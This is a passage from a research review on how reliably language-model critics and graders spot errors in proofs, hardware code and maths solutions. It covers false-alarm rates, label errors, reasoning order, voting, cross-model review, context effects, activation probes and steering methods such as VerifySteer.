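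The last finding is the closest to a false alarm on an unusual step, but Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how often it happened, or how many of the different approaches were fully correct. The model might have graded the same approach less harshly without the instructor's solution to compare it with. In Ma and colleagues' test on olympiad proofs, graders gave higher scores on average when the marking scheme included a reference solution. Both results could be true if a reference raises scores for proofs that resemble it and lowers them for proofs that don't.

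*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of proofs, covering 272 university-level problems in ten areas of mathematics. Five language models wrote the proofs, and 48 experts scored them from 0 to 1. The experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference. Seven language models then graded the same proofs, including reasoning models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3.

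The graders were mainly too lenient. If a score of at least 0.9 counts as a pass, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. False alarms were rarer. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, failing 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed. Because about two-thirds of all the proofs were good enough to pass, these false alarms made up roughly three in ten of DeepSeek-V3's rejections.

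The averages also hide differences between subjects. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because experts accept proofs that leave routine steps unstated, while the models mark them down. In algorithms, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.07 lower than the experts did, and Gemini 3 Pro scored them 0.05 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suspect that the models penalized correct pseudo-code for looking different from what they had seen in training. The researchers did not test either explanation by varying the proofs, and the gaps in algorithms are small.

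Another comparison suggests that graders may be fairly tolerant of unexpected tools. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the models a second marking scheme, which told them to penalize advanced theorems that a student on the course would first have to derive. Average marks hardly changed, falling from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example. The change could also be small because the graders already penalized advanced methods under the first scheme, but the marks were high to begin with, so most of these proofs can't have lost much under either scheme. The size of the effect on proofs that used such theorems is unknown without a count of those proofs.

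Neither study varies only how conventional a correct step is, and PRMBench's category of alternative correct solutions doesn't either. For √(x + 7) = x + 1, a matched comparison would use the squaring solution and the decreasing-function solution, written at similar length and in similar detail. Each would also need a flawed version. The squaring solution could report both roots of the squared equation, and the other could stop after showing that 2 works. The critics would see no reference solution. The comparison would need many problems, because derivatives may be harder for a critic than squaring, and a single problem couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. The unusual method would have to be the easier one in about half of the problems.

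### When the label is wrong

All these false-alarm rates assume that the work labeled correct really is correct. All twelve critics rejected one of Mahmud's "correct" modules, and Mahmud found that they had read the specification properly. For one combination of inputs, the specification called for an output of 1, but the module gave 0, and the official test had not caught the difference. This module accounts for 12 of the 325 false alarms. It also accounts for one of the only two false alarms that Claude Haiku 5.5 raised with thinking on.

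Label errors matter more for proofs, where an expert can miss a gap in the argument. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* while testing a strict rule for combining checks. A critic examines a proof several times, and the proof fails if any one check reports an error. A majority vote would ignore an error that only one check found, and in their tests it barely improved on a single check.

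The simplest version of the rule repeats the same check. The version that worked best first checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

The rule can only increase the number of false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags a correct proof with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n checks flags it is then

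1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, flagged 8.3% of the correct proofs in a set of 1,000 graded olympiad solutions when it checked each proof once. With seven checks, it flagged far fewer than the 45% expected if the checks were independent. The table's detection rate for a single check is calculated from the published F1.

| GPT-5-mini | Errors detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
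| One check | 66% | 8.3% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Up to seven checks | 81.6% | 15.0% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Judged by the original labels, the rule mostly made GPT-5-mini more likely to flag proofs and hardly improved its ability to tell flawed proofs from correct ones. The checks were also far from independent, since they tended to flag the same proofs. This could be either because the critic kept repeating the same mistake or because some of those proofs really were flawed.

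Huang and colleagues therefore reviewed some apparent false alarms by hand. They call these "false negatives" because they treat a correct proof as the positive case. They classed an objection as critical if it identified an error or a serious gap that undermined the proof, minor if the fault was easy to fix, and baseless if the critic had misunderstood something. All four critics in the table can reason at length.

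| Critic | Reviewed | Baseless | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

For the three stronger critics, about half or more of the apparent false alarms were errors that the original graders had missed. If half of GPT-5-mini's false alarms are real errors, its false-alarm rate with up to seven checks falls from 15.0% to about 8%. With only 20 cases reviewed, the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. Counting minor faults as errors too would lower the rate to between 3% and 4%, but whether an easily repaired slip makes a proof wrong depends on the marking standard.

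Label errors explain few of the false alarms from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weakest critic. Eighteen of its 20 objections were baseless, and its ability to reason at length did not prevent them. An audit of one critic's false alarms therefore can't be used to correct another critic's false-alarm rate.

The review was also one-sided because it covered only proofs that the graders had accepted and a critic had rejected, where any correction favors the critic. Proofs that both had accepted may also contain errors, and each such proof would lower the critic's detection rate. Huang and colleagues also saw the critic's objections before making their judgments, and a specific objection can make a debatable gap look more serious. A fairer audit would mix the rejected proofs with others that the critic had accepted and hide the critic's verdicts from the reviewers.

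Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have marked some valid proofs as wrong when they took a non-standard route. A critic that rightly accepted such a proof would be scored as missing an error. This matters most for research on unusual steps, because the proofs that critics find strange may be the same ones that human graders misjudge.

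False alarms also do harm when a solver revises its work after each objection. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, worth 42 points in total. It scored 13 when it answered directly, 17 when it revised each proof in response to twelve repeated checks, and 22 with the progressive version of the rule. But on the fifth problem it scored 6 out of 7 without checking and 4 with either method. These were separate attempts, so the drop may be due to chance. On another set of hard competition problems, they also found that revision turned some correct solutions into wrong ones, although accuracy rose overall.

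## What makes a critic more or less robust

The critic caught more errors under Huang and colleagues' strict rule mainly because the rule made it more likely to object. Other remedies can also shift this criterion (c) without raising sensitivity (d′). The cautious instructions in JUPE mainly shifted c, while SPC's adversarial training raised d′ modestly and marking schemes brought graders' rankings closer to the experts'.

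### Reasoning before the verdict

In Mahmud's hardware test, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 222 of 228 modules correctly both with and without extended thinking. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the model had little room to improve and its answers were nearly as long without thinking. Reasoning seems to matter more when the model would otherwise give a very short answer. The two Qwen models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested answered very briefly without thinking, and they raised far fewer false alarms with it on.

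GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B, none of them reasoning-model critics, typically wrote fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardware test, compared with about 480 for Haiku without thinking. Mahmud's default prompt put the verdict before the reason. A second prompt put the reason first and also told the critic to use it to trace the module's signals, operators and timing step by step. Accuracy rose by 16 points for GPT-4.1, 12 for GPT-4.1 mini and 11 for Gemma 4.

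Mahmud ran all four combinations on these three critics to find out which change mattered. For each prompt, the table pools the critics' 342 verdicts on buggy modules and 342 on correct ones.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Bugs missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 2.6% | 50.3% | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Verdict first, then trace the code | 72.2% | 2.9% | 51.5% | 1.9 | −1.0 |
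| Reason first | 81.4% | 8.8% | 28.1% | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Trace the code first, then give the verdict | 86.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 2.3 | −0.2 |

Moving the reason to the front nearly halved the false alarms, but the critics also missed 30 bugs instead of 9. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so the new order mostly weakened a strong tendency to reject. The tracing instruction then removed another third of the false alarms without adding any misses, which looks like a gain in sensitivity. The two GPT models account for all the extra misses. Gemma 4 missed between two and four bugs under every prompt, so the change of order alone seems to have helped it. The d′ values are rough because there were so few misses.

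The same tracing instruction did not help when the critic gave its verdict first, although it tripled the length of the output. A language model writes its answer in order, so reasoning that follows the verdict cannot change it. In 15 responses to the default prompt, the critic gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. For example, Gemma 4 accepted a module that should have computed the logical operation XNOR, then explained that the code computed XOR and was buggy. When it gave its reasoning first, the critic judged all 15 cases correctly.

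Critics that already reasoned at length gained little from the second prompt, and none of their changes was statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length, had fewer false alarms (down from 41% to 29%) but more misses (up from 26% to 36%). Its d′ stayed at about 0.9, so the lower false-alarm rate did not reflect a better ability to tell errors from correct work.

### Several votes from one critic

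Taking the majority verdict of five attempts did not make GPT-5.4 more accurate when Mahmud sampled its answers with some randomness. Single attempts were wrong in 16% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 17%. Repeated attempts should remove mistakes that are due to chance, and if these attempts had been independent, the majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. But all five gave the same wrong verdict on 28 modules, and they disagreed on only 16.

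Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasons before answering, behaved similarly. Compared with a single answer produced without random sampling, voting did not raise accuracy for any of the three critics and lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Between 93% and 94% of modules received five identical votes, and voting can't correct a mistake that the critic makes every time.

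Voting did change the results when critics had to name the faulty step, though not always by finding more errors. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of recent competition problems. Majority voting over eight attempts raised its accuracy on correct solutions from 78.6% to 92.1%, but its accuracy on flawed ones only from 18.0% to 18.8%. One possible reason is that false alarms on a correct solution often fall on different steps. If three attempts flag three different steps and two find no error, the answer −1, meaning no error, gets the most votes. When a solution has a subtle error, the attempts that miss it also all answer −1.

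### A second opinion from another model

Critics from different developers might make different mistakes. Mahmud formed majority votes from three models from different providers, choosing the trio on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The vote was right on 222 modules, the same number as Haiku without thinking, but it missed one bug and raised five false alarms, whereas Haiku missed four and raised two. A trio chosen with hindsight did slightly better, at 98.2%, but that figure overstates what a new user could expect.

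The rule for combining critics' verdicts can shift the criterion for flagging an error. Flagging a module only if both Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected gave four misses and one false alarm. Flagging it if either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash objected gave no misses and 16 false alarms. Disagreement is also a useful warning. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were right about 217 of them, which left only nine disagreements for an engineer to settle by simulation.

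In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026; a different Song from PRMBench's) tested second opinions on code, tutorials and presentation scripts rather than mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 documents, each with five planted errors. Some reviews came from Opus 4.6 in a new session, and others from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not vary how much the reviewers reasoned.

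When each document was reviewed twice, the original model and another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The reviewers did find partly different errors: of the planted errors that either the original model or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41%, compared with a 52% overlap between separate sessions of the same model.

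These figures show wider coverage but provide little information about false alarms. A finding counted as correct only if its location and keywords matched one of the five planted errors, so reporting a real error that nobody had planted would lower a reviewer's precision as much as inventing one. The experiment also had no clean documents on which to measure a false-alarm rate, so a second reviewer's extra findings could reflect a lower threshold for reporting errors.

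Song also excluded one run of same-conversation self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The original model's remaining reviews, unlike those by the other models, have no raw output to check against. This weakens the comparison between 42.7% and 56.7%, since the lower figure comes entirely from those reviews.

### Arguing for each possible grade

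MABGrader, the system that Ospanov and colleagues built for olympiad proofs, uses repeated judgments differently. It does not ask for a grade outright. The model first writes a defense of every grade from 0 to 7, then acts as a judge and rates how fair each one is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1. After rating each grade once, it chooses which one to examine next by finding the highest value of

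m + w√(2 ln t / n),

where m is the grade's average rating so far, n is the number of ratings it has received, t is the current round and w is a constant, set to 0.25 in the main tests. The first term favors grades that have done well. The second favors grades that the judge has rarely examined.

Suppose that after eight rounds a grade of 3 has a rating of 0.75 and a grade of 4 has 0.5. The system examines the 3 again and the judge gives it 0.5, so its average falls to 0.625. In round 10, the formula gives about 1.00 for the 3 and 1.04 for the 4, which scores higher because the judge has rated it only once. The system therefore examines the 4 next. This method puts more effort into close decisions and little into grades that look clearly wrong. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among slot machines.

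Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, Ma and colleagues' system, and its grading error was 14% lower. The gain in kappa could come from a better criterion, better sensitivity or both, because kappa doesn't separate them. Having to defend a low grade pushes the model to search for faults it might otherwise miss, though it could also invent some. The same model writes and judges every defense, so if it can't follow a step, arguing for eight grades is unlikely to help.

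### What the critic has already seen

Critics in automated pipelines often judge one piece of work after another, sometimes repairing what they flag. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether an earlier audit and repair affects a critic's next verdict. When the critic judged a solution, its context contained a complete exchange in which it had audited and repaired a different one. The request for the new verdict was the same in every condition. In a control condition, the earlier exchange was similar in length but covered an unrelated task.

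The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms for all three critics under all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. The next table shows the critics with no history and after an audit and repair, under the main wording and with thinking off. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
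|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.22 → 2.32 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.02 → 2.05 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.37 → 1.40 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

The critics became more lenient, with no clear gain in sensitivity (d′). The change in leniency (c) was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations of critic and wording, while the change in d′ was significant in none. But the test for d′ was by design only half as sensitive, and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so a small improvement remains possible.

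Leniency helped here because these critics objected too often. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged that 41 were plainly wrong, eight reflected a stricter but defensible standard, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the label. The same shift toward leniency would harm a critic that already missed many errors.

When the two Qwen models reasoned first, their false alarms also fell, by 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the control, or a little under a fifth of their much lower starting rates. Again, c rose and d′ did not change. Reasoning therefore made the shift smaller in absolute terms but did not remove it.

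An earlier exchange in which Ministral had found and repaired a real error lowered its false alarms by 5.6 points more than an ordinary exchange did. This contradicts the simple explanation that the critic repeats its last verdict, so that finding one solution correct makes it more likely to accept the next. Removing the repair from the exchange weakened the effect in some models but not others, so no single part of the history accounts for it. Not all critics react this way. An earlier audit slightly raised false alarms in one of two Gemma models that Mazaheri and Mazaheri had set aside because their false-alarm rates barely responded to instructions to be stricter or more lenient.

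The history in that experiment concerned a different problem. A critic that reviews successive drafts of the same proof also sees its own earlier objections and the author's answers to them. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that worked this way on ten research problems in the FirstProof challenge. One copy of GPT-5.5-Pro wrote and revised the proofs, and another acted as critic, both at the highest reasoning setting. The critic kept its history for three rounds at a time. If it accepted a proof, a new copy with no history had to accept it too.

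On the tenth problem, the critic with a history accepted seven intermediate versions, and the fresh critics rejected all seven. The challenge's referees also found the final proof incomplete. A critic that has asked for particular repairs may start to check whether the author made them instead of whether the whole proof works, although Schmitt and colleagues did not test this explanation. The fresh critics also read only versions that the first critic had accepted, so the comparison could show errors the first critic missed but not those it caught. Another critic with its own history might also have rejected some of those versions.

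The fresh critics were sometimes wrong. On the eighth problem, one accepted a solution that the referees rejected because its central claim had no proof, either in the text or in the works it cited. On the third, the critic rejected every version, even though the referees judged the result correct and asked only for minor revisions. Ten problems are too few to show whether starting afresh makes a critic better at telling sound solutions from flawed ones or mainly makes it stricter. A direct test would give both kinds of critic the same mixture of sound and flawed final drafts.

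### Unnoticed or unreported

When Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5-Pro only the submitted solution to the eighth problem, it partly identified the previously missed flaw but recommended no more than minor revisions, apparently underestimating how much depended on it. After reading a human solution, it recognized that the missing part was substantial.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may also contain signs of an error that don't appear in its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) looked for such signs in four small models, one of which they ran with and without thinking. The models worked through arithmetic problems in stages, and the researchers replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the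 altered contexts from the originals.

Given a random pair of one altered and one original context, the probe ranked the altered one as more suspicious over 98% of the time. Yet when the models answered without thinking, their answers never expressed doubt. A probe trained on four kinds of error also detected a fifth, with scores above 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the signal did not depend on a single kind of mistake.

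However, the probe could not predict which altered contexts would lead to a wrong final answer, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues also had the models recompute the faulty value, which made the probe react far less often but did not improve accuracy to match. They therefore claim only that the activations contain information about the error, not that the models use it.

It is also doubtful that the models "know" about the error. A probe may detect that a wrong number clashes with the surrounding text even if the model has not identified a mistake. In the runs where the models expressed no doubt, they were solving the problems and had not been told to check the earlier answers, so their silence is not a missed detection in the sense used for critics. A separate test told them to recheck but measured whether their final answers improved, not whether they reported the error.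 With thinking on, the probe's score barely changed, while accuracy on altered problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. But accuracy on unaltered problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so the thinking mode was working badly in general.

Phan and colleagues found stronger evidence that a model can act on an error without mentioning it. They tested four reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. In one case, an inserted error, 3 + 4 = 6, carried through the reasoning to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer of $18. The R1 models recovered silently in this way in 55–78% of grade-school problems with an inserted error, and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected it openly.

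Phan and colleagues checked whether the models had remembered the answers or solved the problems again. They repeated the test with unpublished problems, and also with the question hidden so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. Silent recoveries still occurred in both versions.

Silent recoveries were much rarer for errors that the models made themselves. Phan and colleagues report rates below 2%, but these are shares of all solutions, most of which contained no error. Among solutions whose reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the published figures imply recovery rates between 0% and about 11%. That is still far below the 55% reported for inserted errors, but models make their own errors on problems they find hard, whereas the inserted errors were often in problems they could otherwise solve. Silent recovery from an inserted error is therefore weak evidence about whether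 a critic recognizes a natural error without saying so.

### Changing strictness from the inside

If activations carry information about errors, altering them might change what a critic reports. Phan and colleagues averaged the activations from silent recoveries, subtracted the average for ordinary correct runs, and added the difference to the models' activations as they acted as critics. This technique, called steering, raised the models' accuracy on flawed solutions by about five points on ProcessBench, whose errors occurred naturally. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it.

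The change also made Qwen3-4B reject correct solutions somewhat more often, although F1 still rose. The words that the added pattern made more likely included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". The pattern may therefore represent a general readiness to object at least as much as an ability to recognize mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues tried to control how readily a critic rejects a step. They had the critic judge each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions that it sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected at the right step. They then compared its activations between the accepting and rejecting judgments, at the paragraph break just before it began writing about the faulty step. The difference gave a "strict" direction, and a similar comparison on correct solutions gave a "lenient" one.

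When applied uniformly, each steering direction reduced one kind of mistake but, as expected, tended to increase the other. For Qwen3-8B on the ProcessBench problems from MATH, the strict direction cut wrongly accepted solutions by up to a third, and the lenient direction cut wrongly rejected solutions by up to 56.5%. Uniform steering therefore mainly shifts the critic's threshold for accepting a solution, although the critic's explanations changed along with its verdicts and often identified the actual miscalculation.

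The selective version, VerifySteer, uses a small trained classifier to estimate from the critic's activations whether the solution is correct. It then steers the critic towards strictness if the solution looks flawed and towards leniency if it looks sound, and leaves doubtful cases alone. It does not steer at paragraph breaks where the activations already point in the chosen direction. The table compares VerifySteer with single attempts and majority votes. The first number is accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic must name the right step, and the second is accuracy on correct ones. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four sets of problems.

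| Critic and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without thinking, ProcessBench | 60.6%, 83.2% | 64.3%, 82.8% (four votes) | 63.7%, 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify | 18.0%, 78.6% | 18.8%, 92.1% (eight votes) | 21.5%, 76.2% |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 28.5%, 76.2% | 28.3%, 87.3% (eight votes) | 37.3%, 81.0% |

FARE-20B, a critic fine-tuned from the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, improved on both flawed and correct solutions, so its gain didn't come only from becoming stricter or more lenient. Qwen3-8B with thinking gained 3.5 points on flawed solutions but lost 2.4 on correct ones, which could be mostly because it became stricter. Without thinking, it gained about three points on flawed solutions and held steady on correct ones. Four votes did about as well there but needed four times the computation.

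Which method looks better also depends on the score. On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with thinking had a higher F1 with VerifySteer than with voting (33.4 against 31.2), but a lower simple average of its accuracies on flawed and correct solutions (49% against 55%). The rankings differ because F1 gives more weight to the lower accuracy. VerifySteer is the better choice if the main goal is to catch errors, and voting if it is to avoid needless repairs. With either method, the critic failed to locate the error in about four out of five flawed solutions.

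VerifySteer's gains also suggest that a critic's activations can contain more information about a solution than its verdict reflects. Part of the improvement, though, comes from the classifier, which was trained on labeled solutions that were not available to the original critic. An automatic process produced those labels, so the classifier may have learned to reproduce errors in them. Comparing VerifySteer with the classifier's verdicts would show how much steering improves on using the classifier alone.
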